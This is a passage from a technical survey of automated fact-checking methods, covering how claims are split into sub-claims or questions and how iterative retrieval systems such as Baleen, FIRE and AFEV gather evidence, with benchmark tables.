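A sub-claim can have too little context or too much. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a generated biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which says that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If "she" is replaced with only "Ann Jansson", a page about another Ann Jansson could support the sub-claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" fixes this. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the sub-claim harder to confirm, since few pages about her mention those details.

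Gunjal and Durrett call a sub-claim with the right amount of added context a *molecular fact*. It must identify the people and events unambiguously, and of the wordings that do so, it should be the one that the most documents would support. Their method uses two prompts. The first has GPT-4 identify the main subject and state, without retrieval, whether several people share that name and what kind of detail, such as occupation or year of birth, would distinguish them. The second has it add that detail to the sub-claim.

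The evaluation used 726 sub-claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page. The researchers also judged 25 rewritten sub-claims from each method by hand.

| Method | Average words | Correct verdicts | Right amount of context | Too much | Still ambiguous |
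|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 7.6 | 68.7% | – | – | – |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| SAFE's rewriting prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 52% | 24% | 24% |

Every kind of rewriting improved the verdicts. The simple prompt, which often added too much context, was slightly more accurate than the molecular method, so the reason to add only a little context must be something other than accuracy in this test.

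Extra details can make a true sub-claim fail verification. One rewrite changed "The album was released in 2018" to say that the *compilation* album "Blackpink in Your Area" came out that year. An article that gives the date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation doesn't support the new sub-claim. Gunjal and Durrett looked for such cases in a set of 812 claims, using generated articles that deliberately left out one fact. Unnecessary additions turned a supported sub-claim into an unsupported one in 1.7% of cases with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt. A biography has dozens of sub-claims, so even a low rate can produce an error or two per text.

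Metropolitansky and Larson object that the molecular method relies on the model's memory, not the text, to identify which people might be confused with each other, and that it always forces an answer. They also doubt that people can tell whether a sub-claim has enough context just by reading it. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear, but if Smith made the remark on a podcast about electric vehicles and opposes regulation in healthcare, a search could find evidence that refutes it.

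Claimify's evaluation tests whether missing context changes a sub-claim's verdict. A model rewrites each sub-claim with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence on the original and the rewrite separately. A sub-claim passes if it needed no more context, or if both versions lead to the same verdict and the evidence found for the original is about the right subject. With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's sub-claims passed, against about 78% for each of the other three methods. The model found something to add to at least 83% of sub-claims from every method, so most missing context made no difference. Some failures may have occurred because the two searches returned different pages.

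Another solution is to keep the context but score it separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that in 2026 France had 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker, which writes facts as subject, relation and object, extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the year and the exclusion in separate facts. VeriScore keeps everything in one sentence, so a wrong year makes the whole sub-claim false. TriQua stores the population as a basic fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. It searches with all three together, but a wrong year makes only one of the three units false.

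This brought the scores closer to human ones. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's score differed from the human score by about 8 percentage points on average, and this varied little across five language models. When Liu and colleagues counted each fact and its qualifiers as a single unit, the difference rose to 9 to 10 points.

### Scores that depend on the decomposer

Wanner and colleagues measured how much the choice of decomposer changes a text's FActScore, the share of its sub-claims that Wikipedia supports. They ran several decomposers on one set of 6,000 biographies, which 12 language models had written about the same 500 people. One decomposer was their own prompt, with worked examples based on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements are built from simple ones about a single property or relation. Another used PredPatt, a program that extracts statements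 from a sentence's grammar, and had a language model tidy up the wording.

| Decomposer | Sub-claims per biography | Removed by the filter | Score before filtering | Score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-Split | 20.2 | 0.2 | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 0.9 | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| Russell-style prompt | 43.5 | 1.2 | 33.0% | 35.6% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 4.0 | 24.1% | 27.6% |

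The same biographies thus scored from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of that range comes from PredPatt, which produced sub-claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The decomposers that used a language model to split the text gave scores within about two points of one another. GPT-4's biographies scored slightly lower than ChatGPT's with PredPatt, but higher with every other decomposer.

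The filter removed few sub-claims but raised the scores by 2.6 to 4.2 points. Removing 0.2 of 20.2 sub-claims from every biography would raise a score of 33.0% by less than half a point, so the removed sub-claims were probably concentrated in a few texts. The data included replies in which a model said it had no information on the person, and a decomposer that invents facts from such replies could lower the average considerably.

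Wanner and colleagues also found that the worked examples in a prompt matter more than the instruction. Two prompts with the same examples but different instructions split the Nash sentence identically. They rated decomposers by the number of faithful sub-claims produced per text, and their own prompt scored highest, at 42.3. Finer splitting raises this score, but so does repetition, since each of the overlapping sub-claims about Nash's degrees counts separately.

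The number of sub-claims still varies widely with the prompt, even with newer models. Magomere and colleagues tested the FActScore and VeriScore prompts on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in six settings. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 sub-claims per input, compared with 8.3 for VeriScore's. They argue that the best sub-claim size depends on the verifier, which may have been trained on statements of a particular length.

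### Comparing automatic splits with human ones

People also have no single correct way to split text. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's splits with those of human annotators on 277 sentences that contained checkable facts. ChatGPT produced more sub-claims than the annotators for 48 sentences and fewer for 18, so the counts differed for 24% of the sentences. For the other 211, the counts matched and the wording was similar, with a word overlap of 0.88.

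The real disagreement may be larger. Wang and colleagues' annotation tool showed people the automatic sub-claims and let them edit them, so the human splits may have started as ChatGPT's. The comparison also dates from 2023, and two splits with the same number of sub-claims may not contain the same facts.

Later researchers have had trouble finding reliable human-written splits to compare with. *DecMetrics* (2025) had to filter incomplete, incorrect and overlapping sub-claims out of the reference splits in the FActScore and WiCE datasets. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses rules to generate the reference splits for one of its benchmarks, and therefore uses the results only to rank decomposers. In another of its tests, the language model Gemini Flash split all 100 sentences, written in the style of social media posts, into single facts on the first attempt. Those sentences join their parts with words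 such as "and" or "because", which makes the places to split fairly easy to find.

Liu and colleagues had two language models judge each sub-claim directly, without reference splits. On the ChatGPT biographies, all three methods they tested were at least 99% faithful. The methods differed more on 200 GPT-4 answers about more abstract subjects, such as psychology and virology. Each range in the table spans the two judges' scores.

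| Method | Faithful to the source | Stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 91–93% | 91–92% |
| VeriScore | 96–97% | 97–98% |
| TriQua | 98–99% | 94–95% |

VeriScore's sub-claims were most often understandable on their own, but they were less faithful than TriQua's. Liu and colleagues read some of VeriScore's sub-claims and found that the method sometimes added context that was not in the source. One of the two judges was the model that had produced the splits, but the other ranked the methods in the same order.

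Neither judge checked for missing facts. RefChecker extracted 5,198 facts from these answers and VeriScore extracted 10,686, so RefChecker may have left out many facts, which its scores would not reflect.

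## Turning a claim into questions to search for

A faithful sub-claim keeps the claim's mistakes, so it can be a poor search query when the claim is false. A *sub-question* can leave the doubtful detail blank. The second half of the *Interstellar* claim could become any of these queries:

| Form | Query |
|---|---|
| Sub-claim | The director of *Interstellar* was born in Canada |
| Yes-or-no question | Was the director of *Interstellar* born in Canada? |
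| Open questions | Who directed *Interstellar*? Where was that person born? |

The wrong word "Canada" in the sub-claim can change which passage ranks first. Suppose BM25 gives "Interstellar" a weight of 4, "director" and "Canada" 2 each, and "born" 1. If the query is the sub-claim, the passage on Denis Villeneuve, a director born in Canada, scores 5 and ranks above the passage that names Nolan, which scores 4. If the query is "Who directed *Interstellar*?", the Nolan passage still scores 4, while the Villeneuve passage scores at most 2, and only if the retriever treats "directed" and "director" as the same word.

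The second open question retrieves a fact that the claim gets wrong. "Where was Christopher Nolan born?" matches a passage about London without naming the city, but the system can write that query only after the first search returns Nolan's name.

A yes-or-no question uses almost the same words as the sub-claim, so searching with it probably works no better than searching with the sub-claim. Its answer is easier to use, because "no" is already a verdict on that part of the claim, while "London" still has to be compared with "Canada". Researchers have used both kinds of question.

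### Questions that assume too much

An open question can also take a disputed fact for granted. "In which Canadian city was the director of *Interstellar* born?" has no correct answer, and a search for it will favour pages about Canada. Linguists call such a built-in assumption a *presupposition*.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, use the claim that a Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928. A decomposer might ask which Bollywood film won that year, which assumes both that a ceremony took place and that a Bollywood film won. The first ceremony was in 1929. Their fix is a second prompt that rewrites each question as a series:

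1. Was there an Oscar in 1928?
2. If so, did any Bollywood film win it?
3. If so, which one?

They supplied the evidence when testing the fix, so the results measure the verifier's verdicts, not its search. The verifier, OpenAI's o4-mini, received the claim and evidence either alone, with ordinary questions, or with rewritten ones. The table gives balanced accuracy on 300 biomedical claims from the BioNLI dataset and on WiCE, for three wordings of the verifier's prompt.

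| Dataset and prompt | No questions | Ordinary questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, first detailed prompt | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| BioNLI, second detailed prompt | 70.8 | 71.3 | 74.8 |
| BioNLI, short prompt | 74.3 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
| WiCE, first detailed prompt | 79.1 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| WiCE, second detailed prompt | 79.4 | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| WiCE, short prompt | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

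On the biomedical claims, rewriting raised the score by 1.3 to 3.5 points over ordinary questions, or about four to ten claims out of 300. On WiCE it changed the score by less than a point, and in two cases lowered it. Roy Dipta and Ferraro also say the method makes results depend less on the prompt's wording. On BioNLI it narrowed the spread between prompts from 6 points to 1.8, but ordinary questions narrowed it further, to 0.5. On FEVER, whose claims average eight words, the method brought no significant gain.

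Rewriting also produces more questions. In one biomedical example, it turned three questions into twelve, each of which would need its own query in a system with open search. Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. In question answering, weak checking of presuppositions also lowers performance on general questions, according to *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026).

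### Knowing the parts but missing the whole

Splitting a claim into separate questions can help both the retriever and the model that answers the questions. In 2022 Press and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models often answered both steps of a two-step question correctly but failed when the steps were combined. Among questions whose steps a model answers correctly, they called the share it gets wrong when the steps are combined the *compositionality gap*. If a model answers both steps correctly for 80 questions but gets only 48 of the 80 combined questions right, its gap is 32/80, or 40%.

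Press and colleagues' Self-Ask prompt has the model write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat these steps until it can answer the original question. Because each follow-up question is short, a search engine can answer it instead of the model.

More recent tests still find a gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on four two-step tasks with 100 examples each. In one task, the models had to give the birth year of a book's author from the title alone, for example by going from *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* to John Boyne to 1971. The models had no documents to consult, so the tests measure how they combine facts from memory.

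| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% to 31% |
| GPT-4o to the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% to 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but further increases in size helped less, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, much as Self-Ask makes a model do, which may be why their gaps are smaller. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that the cause of o4-mini's improvement is hard to establish because the model is proprietary. They also prompted the models with bare pairs such as a title and a year, while Press and colleagues used full questions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

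*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found the same problem in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, which got 119 of 120 single steps right but only 35 of 60 combined questions. They often stopped at the bridge entity, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The failure rate was lower in the multilingual question-answering tests of *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), where models that had answered both sub-questions correctly failed the combined question in up to 18% of cases.

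The second step seems to be weaker. Research reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that larger models are better at working out the bridge entity internally but hardly better at using it to reach the answer. Asking "Where was Christopher Nolan born?" as a separate question removes that difficulty, because the bridge entity is now in the text the model reads.

### Questions that the claim only implies

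Some of the questions that decide a verdict are not stated in the claim. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) studies these questions with ClaimDecomp, a set of 1,200 political claims from PolitiFact, each with more than three verbs, and 6,555 yes-or-no sub-questions. For each claim, two annotators read it and the paragraph in which PolitiFact's fact-checkers justified their rating, then wrote the questions that the paragraph answers. Each annotator wrote 2.7 questions per claim on average.

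One claim, from a Facebook post in January 2021, was that Nancy Pelosi had bought Tesla shares worth $1.25 million one day before Joe Biden ordered the whole federal fleet to go electric. The annotator wrote three questions:

- Did Pelosi buy the stock the day before Biden signed an order about electric vehicles?
- Does the order require all federal vehicles to be electric?
- Were the purchases improper insider trading?

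The first two are *literal* questions, which a decomposer can form by rearranging the claim. The third is an *implied* question. The post never mentions insider trading but implies it by putting the purchase next to the order. A system that checked only the dates, the amount and the order could find them all accurate and still miss the accusation. Generating the third question requires knowing that a politician could profit from advance knowledge of a policy, and that this is why someone would write the post.

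Chen and colleagues sorted 285 questions from 100 claims by hand and found about two literal questions and one implied question per claim. On average, 56% of the words in a literal question also appeared in the claim, compared with 28% for an implied one. Most implied questions required knowledge of the subject (39%) or of the background to the claim (38%). Another 17% were about what the speaker meant to suggest, like the one about insider trading. The remaining 7% tested a statistic, for example by asking whether the country with the most gun deaths also has the highest rate.

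The researchers then trained a language model, T5, to write the questions, and one researcher judged its output on 50 claims. Given the claim and basic details such as the speaker and date, T5 recovered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. Adding the fact-checkers' paragraph raised these figures to 95% and 50%, but that paragraph would not exist for a new claim.

They also used a small search task to test whether the questions help find evidence. For each of the 50 claims, a system had to pick out the relevant paragraphs from the about 12 in PolitiFact's full article. Three of the four systems were models trained to judge whether one text supports another. The researchers turned the questions into statements for these models and added negated versions to find evidence against the claim. The table gives F1 scores.

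| System | Whole claim | T5's questions | Annotators' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| Support model trained on DocNLI | 36.9 | 44.7 | 59.6 |
| Support model trained on MNLI | 35.2 | 41.0 | 48.8 |
| Support model trained on NQ-NLI | 40.9 | 38.8 | 34.5 |

Random choice scored 24.9 and people scored 69.0. The annotators' questions helped three of the four systems, and generated questions helped two. But the annotators had an advantage because they had read the fact-checkers' conclusions and may have reused words from the article being searched.

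### Searching the open web

A harder test is to search the web as it was when someone made the claim. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this for ClaimDecomp's 200 test claims in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*. Their system used a language model to write ten yes-or-no questions per claim and searched Bing for each, excluding fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim. It then summarised the most relevant pages, and a trained classifier chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings.

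| Evidence given to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 27.5 |
| Pages found by searching for the claim | 24.5% | 18.0 |
| Pages found with the annotators' questions | 27.5% | 28.1 |
| Pages found with ten generated questions | 33.0% | 34.5 |
| The fact-checkers' own paragraph | 57.5% | 57.8 |

Searching for the claim itself was no better than not searching. The generated questions did better than the annotators' questions, even though the annotators could see the answer when they wrote them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because each claim had ten generated questions and only about three from annotators, so the generated ones returned more pages. Part of the gain over a single search may therefore come from running more searches.

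Removing the date and site limits, apart from a ban on PolitiFact itself, raised accuracy to 49.0%. Most of that rise probably came from other organisations' fact-checks, which the system could now find and copy. With the limits in place, the web often lacked the answers. In a human review of 50 claims, 36 had at least one question that the retrieved summaries could not answer.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a larger dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, an annotator wrote questions, usually two or three, answered them from web pages that predated the claim, and gave a verdict. Another annotator then gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers dropped the claim if the new verdicts also differed.

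One claim is that the United States has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The first two answers support it, with total emissions of 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017. The third question is whether emissions rose after 2017, and the answer is an estimated 3.4% rise in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A search for the claim's own words might well have returned only evidence of the fall.

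Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined Google results for 20 claims by hand. Searches with the claim and model-written questions found useful evidence for nine claims, and the annotators' questions would have found it for 16. The sample is small, and here too the annotators had read the fact-check, but the difference suggests that writing good questions is a large part of the problem. A smaller, older model also wrote better search questions than a newer one, which the researchers attributed to its wider range of topics.

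### What the AVeriTeC competitions measured

AVeriTeC became a public competition in 2024, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A correct verdict counted only if the system's questions and answers were close enough in wording to the annotators'. The winner among 21 entries scored 63%, and the organisers' baseline scored 11%.

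Many of the top teams reported that searching with generated questions as well as the claim was essential. The second-placed system, HerO, instead had a language model write imaginary documents about the claim, searched with those, and wrote its questions only after it had found the evidence. Generating questions is therefore one of several ways to add search terms that the claim lacks.

The organisers prepared a collection of documents for each claim, partly by searching Google for the annotators' questions and answers, and most teams searched that collection. It was guaranteed to contain the evidence, so the scores probably overstate performance on the open web. For some claims, the collection also included fact-checkers' articles about the claim itself.

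The score could also deny a system credit for asking reasonable questions that differed from the annotators' questions. When two sets of annotators independently annotated the same 100 claims, their questions and answers had an average similarity of 0.22, below the 0.25 that a system needed for credit. For example, to compare alcohol consumption in South Africa with that of other countries, one annotator might ask for its rank in Africa and another for the average number of litres per person.

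The 2025 competition, described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), replaced word matching with a language model that checks how many of the annotators' facts appear in the system's evidence. It also limited entrants to openly available models, one graphics processor and an average of one minute per claim. The best of seven entries scored 33.17%.

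The drop from 63% does not mean that systems got worse, since the claims, limits and measure all changed. Changing the measure alone could reorder the teams. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) reproduces a leaderboard in which the paper's own winning system scored 0.41 on the old measure and 0.33 on the new one, while another team's system scored 0.49 and 0.20.

Verdict accuracy alone is easier to compare than scores that also require evidence. On AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 75.2% accuracy for HerO and 53.2% for GPT-4o with no evidence. Always answering "refuted" would score 61%, because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false.

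### Planning queries for numerical claims

Claims about numbers and dates often depend on an unstated rule or baseline. One example is the claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, breached election protocol by addressing a rally in Howrah on April 6. The claim contains enough detail to search for the rally, but a checker also needs to know that India bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote and that Howrah voted on April 10. The rally was therefore not a breach.

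The missing year can also lead to the wrong evidence. The rally took place in 2021, but Prabhu (2024), in *Towards Improving Retrieval for the Verification of Natural Numerical Claims*, lists a passage on the dates of India's 2019 general election as ideal evidence.

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) compares ways of writing queries for numerical claims. Its dataset, QuanTemp++, has about 15,000 claims and 165,700 pieces of evidence. All but one of the methods wrote several queries per claim. To merge the results, the system put the scores from each query on a common scale and ranked each document by its highest score, so a document that answered only one question well could still rank near the top.

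| Queries | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Questions in the style of ClaimDecomp | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Sub-tasks in the style of Pan and colleagues' programs | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Queries from a small model trained on the fact-checker-based queries | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Queries based on the fact-checkers' explanation | 0.54 | 0.82 |

None of the methods that saw only the claim did better in the top ten results than searching with the claim itself, although they found somewhat more in the top 100. The queries based on the explanation did far better, but the test favours them. V and colleagues had used those same queries to collect the evidence from the web, so the documents that count as relevant are ones the queries had already found.

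Better retrieval improved the verdicts only a little. Macro-F1 was 55.3 with the claim as the query, 56.5 to 57.3 with the other methods that used only the claim, and 58.9 with the explanation-based queries. V and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers' poor handling of numbers and suggest using the accuracy of the final verdict to train the decomposer.

They also conclude that a decomposer needs background information before it can ask the right questions, and propose using the results of early queries to write later ones. The ClaimDecomp paper had made the same point in 2022, noting that good questions require evidence that itself takes good questions to find. For the Modi claim, a first search for India's rules on election rallies could return a page on the "silence period", and that phrase would make a better second query than any wording in the claim.

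## Searching step by step, with each query built on the last result

Most iterative retrieval systems follow some version of this loop:

```
notes = []
for round in 1 .. max_rounds:
    query    = write_query(claim, notes)
    passages = retrieve(query)
    notes    = notes + useful_facts(passages)
    if enough(claim, notes):
        break
return verdict(claim, notes)
```

For the *Interstellar* claim, two rounds are enough:

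| Round | Query | Passage found | Added to the notes | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who directed *Interstellar*? | *Interstellar* is a film by Christopher Nolan. | Nolan directed *Interstellar* | No, his birthplace is unknown |
| 2 | Where was Christopher Nolan born? | Christopher Nolan was born in London. | Nolan was born in London | Yes, this refutes the claim |

In round 2, the query now contains Nolan's name, so the passage on his birth ranks near the top. A search with the whole claim would miss that passage. The loop can stop without looking up Cameron, but it would need a third round if Nolan had been born in Canada.

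Mishra and colleagues describe the loop in more general terms. At each step a policy, usually a language model, reads the memory and chooses an action, such as searching, reasoning or stopping. The loop adds the result to the memory and ends when the policy chooses to stop or reaches a step limit.

Systems differ mainly in what they keep between rounds and how they decide when to stop. Keeping whole passages preserves every detail but soon makes the query or prompt very long. Short notes may leave out a fact that a later round needs. Stopping too early can leave part of the claim unchecked, while stopping too late costs money and adds irrelevant text.

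### Retrievers trained to make several hops

The first systems of this kind were retrievers trained on chains of documents. *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the embedding retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built for single searches. The system first encodes the question as a vector and searches with it. It then encodes the question together with a retrieved passage and searches again, so the second query vector can reflect Nolan's name.

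The system keeps several candidates for the first passage and scores each pair of passages by adding the dot products from the two searches. Suppose passage A scores 10 in the first search and passage B scores 9. If the best follow-up to A scores 5 and the best follow-up to B scores 8, the pair starting with B ranks higher, with 17 against 15. The system can therefore recover from a slightly wrong ranking in the first search.

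Xiong and colleagues fixed the number of hops at two, which suited both of their test sets. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose questions need two Wikipedia passages, recall@2 was 65.9%, against 25.2% for a single search with an embedding retriever. On the FEVER claims that need several documents, the system found 69.1% of the evidence, while a method that looked up the names in the claim found 53.8%. When training did not use the order of the passages, recall@2 on HotpotQA fell to 17.6%, worse than a single search.

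Xiong and colleagues also tested whether explicit sub-questions would work better. For 100 HotpotQA questions with a bridge entity, they took human-written sub-questions, filled in the correct bridge entity, and searched with a single-hop retriever. Recall@10 was slightly higher than with their own system (64.7% against 63.7%), but recall@2 was lower (50.0% against 54.9%). They suggest that a detail in one sub-question can help find the document for the other, and that this help is lost when the question is split. A retriever trained on chains may therefore gain little from decomposition, although the test was small and used questions rather than claims.

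Adding whole passages makes the query longer at every hop. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2021), in *Baleen*, kept only the most relevant sentences. One HoVer claim says that the most valuable player (MVP) of a game umpired by Red Flaherty entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. Baleen's queries grow like this:

1. The claim alone finds Flaherty's page, which lists the World Series he umpired: 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970.
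2. The claim plus that sentence finds the page on the 1965 World Series, whose MVP was Sandy Koufax.
3. The claim plus both sentences finds Koufax's page, which confirms that he is in the Hall of Fame.

Most of the second query is unrelated to the 1965 World Series, since it also mentions three other years and the Hall of Fame. Baleen handles this with a multi-vector retriever that adds up only the strongest token matches, so a passage can rank highly by matching one part of the query very well.

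HoVer does not record the order in which to find the documents, so Baleen infers it during training. At each hop, Baleen trains a retriever on all the gold passages still to be found, then treats those the retriever ranks highest as the ones to find next.

Baleen always runs four rounds of search on HoVer and two on HotpotQA. On HoVer, its retrieval accuracy exceeded 90% with 100 passages, 17 points above a strong baseline that also searched in rounds. That baseline was more than 30 points above HoVer's original TF-IDF system.

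Accumulated evidence can still pull the query away from the claim. In *MRR-FV* (2025), Zheng and colleagues measured this drift by the similarity between the query and the claim. When the query was the claim plus all earlier evidence, similarity fell from 0.85 at the first hop to 0.71 at the third. They trained a small model to compress the claim and evidence into one short query, which kept the similarity at 0.79. A second model then generates the next piece of evidence word by word, choosing only words that continue a sentence in the candidate pool.

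MRR-FV's gains were modest. On HoVer, its retrieval F1 was 82.4 for two hops, 83.6 for three and 81.2 for four, each about one point above Baleen. On FEVER's test set, removing the compressor lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 80.1%, and replacing the rounds with one search lowered it to 79.7%. These small effects are unsurprising because most FEVER claims need only one article. High similarity to the claim is also an imperfect goal, since a query about Nolan's birthplace has to differ from the *Interstellar* claim to be useful.

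MRR-FV also runs a preset number of hops. Zheng and colleagues found that too many or too few hops lowered its scores, and that the best number differed between datasets. A fixed number is awkward in practice because a fact-checker does not know in advance how many documents a claim needs.

### Prompts that decide when to search

Large language models made it possible to run the loop without training a retriever for it. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) introduced IRCoT, which has a model write one sentence of reasoning, uses that sentence as the next query, and adds the results to the prompt. The loop usually ends when a sentence states the answer. *ReAct* (2022) has the model alternate between written thoughts and actions, such as a search, until it gives an answer. Both methods keep the whole history in the prompt.

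SAFE uses a similar loop to check facts with Google. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) point out in *FIRE* that SAFE writes its queries one after another but always runs a fixed number of searches and judges the claim only at the end. An easy claim therefore gets as many searches as a hard one.

FIRE uses a single prompt to decide whether to return a verdict or search again. The model receives the claim and the evidence so far, which is empty at the start, and reasons step by step. If it is confident, it returns a verdict of true or false. Otherwise it writes one Google query that should bring new information, and FIRE adds the results to the evidence for the next round. After a set number of searches, a final prompt forces a verdict. The model judges its own confidence, and FIRE does not calculate a probability.

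Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with SAFE on 559 claims from three datasets for testing the factual accuracy of chatbot answers. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores they report for true and false claims.

| Model and method | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Cost of all 559 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SAFE | 80.5 | 70.0 | 76.0 | $9.27 |
| GPT-4o, FIRE | 79.0 | 70.0 | 77.5 | $3.95 |
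| GPT-4o, FIRE without search | 72.5 | 71.0 | 79.5 | $1.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SAFE | 77.0 | 59.5 | 74.0 | $3.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FIRE | 73.0 | 62.0 | 79.0 | $0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FIRE without search | 66.5 | 60.0 | 75.0 | $0.11 |

FIRE performed about as well as SAFE for much less money. SAFE's search cost works out to five searches per claim at roughly $0.00105 each, while FIRE with GPT-4o-mini made about one search for every three claims. The paper's main savings figures, 7.6 times lower model costs and 16.5 times lower search costs, compare FIRE with the average of several older systems that used GPT-4o-mini.

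However, these claims are a weak test of iterative search, because most state a single fact and GPT-4o did slightly better without searching on two of the three datasets. FIRE might not search at all for the *Interstellar* claim, because a large model has probably memorized where Nolan was born. Answering from memory can also cause errors. Xie and colleagues attributed 16 of the 135 errors they examined to false facts in the model's memory and 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence.

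They also found that the model often repeated a query even when the prompt asked for new information. On 631 development claims, they ended the loop whenever two consecutive queries or results were nearly identical. Search costs fell from $0.44 to $0.29 with no loss of accuracy. Requiring at least one search per claim raised search costs to $0.83 and did not improve the verdicts.

Usmanova and colleagues tested a similar design on harder claims. After one search, their verifier either returned a verdict or triggered a second search. It triggered a second search for about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims and a third of the climate claims.

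| Evidence | AVeriTeC accuracy (63 claims) | Climate accuracy (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Second search on request | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The second search raised the number of correct verdicts by six on AVeriTeC and lowered it by two on the climate claims. The samples are too small for either result to be conclusive, but the results on AVeriTeC are far from those with gold evidence.

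### Writing one sub-claim at a time

FIRE leaves the claim whole and changes only the query, while AFEV, which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fact in Fragments*, splits the claim during the search. It writes one sub-claim, checks it, and uses the result to write the next. Many decomposers write all the sub-claims before searching, so they cannot use the names that the search finds.

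Each check takes the five passages closest to the sub-claim and keeps the best two. GPT-3.5 receives these and one worked example, and returns a verdict and a one-sentence reason. The loop stores the sub-claims, verdicts and reasons, but not the passages. Before each new round, GPT-3.5 judges whether the sub-claims so far cover the whole meaning of the claim, and the loop stops if they do.

The paper's example is a claim about an ambassador of the football club that trains at the Ciutat Esportiva Joan Gamper. According to the claim, the ambassador starred in the film *Kickboxer: Retaliation* and won the Ballon d'Or and the FIFA World Player of the Year award. AFEV first checks that the training ground belongs to a Catalan club, and its written explanation identifies the club as FC Barcelona. The next sub-claim therefore refers to an ambassador of "FC Barcelona" instead of "that football club".

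The third sub-claim names Lionel Messi, but the footballer in the film is Ronaldinho. Messi has also won both awards, so the mistake would not change the verdict, but it shows how a name can enter the notes without evidence and pass into every later query.

On 4,000 HoVer claims, removing parts of the system had surprisingly little effect:

| Version of AFEV | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 78.9% |
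| All sub-claims written at once | 77.7% |
| No splitting | 77.0% |
| No evidence, but with worked examples | 77.4% |
| No evidence or worked examples | 77.2% |

Writing sub-claims one at a time added 1.2 points over writing them all at once, though a second table in the paper gives 77.0% for the all-at-once version, which would make the gain 1.8 points. The full system took 0.94 hours, against 0.86 for the version that split the claim once, so iterating added little time.

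Retrieval added less than two points, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had already learned many of the facts in training. The search was also probably easier than an open search of Wikipedia. AFEV found over 99% of the gold evidence, but so did some much simpler systems in the same comparison. AFEV did better against other prompted methods on RAWFC, a set of 200 claims with three labels, where its F1 was 60.2 and ReAct's was 49.8.

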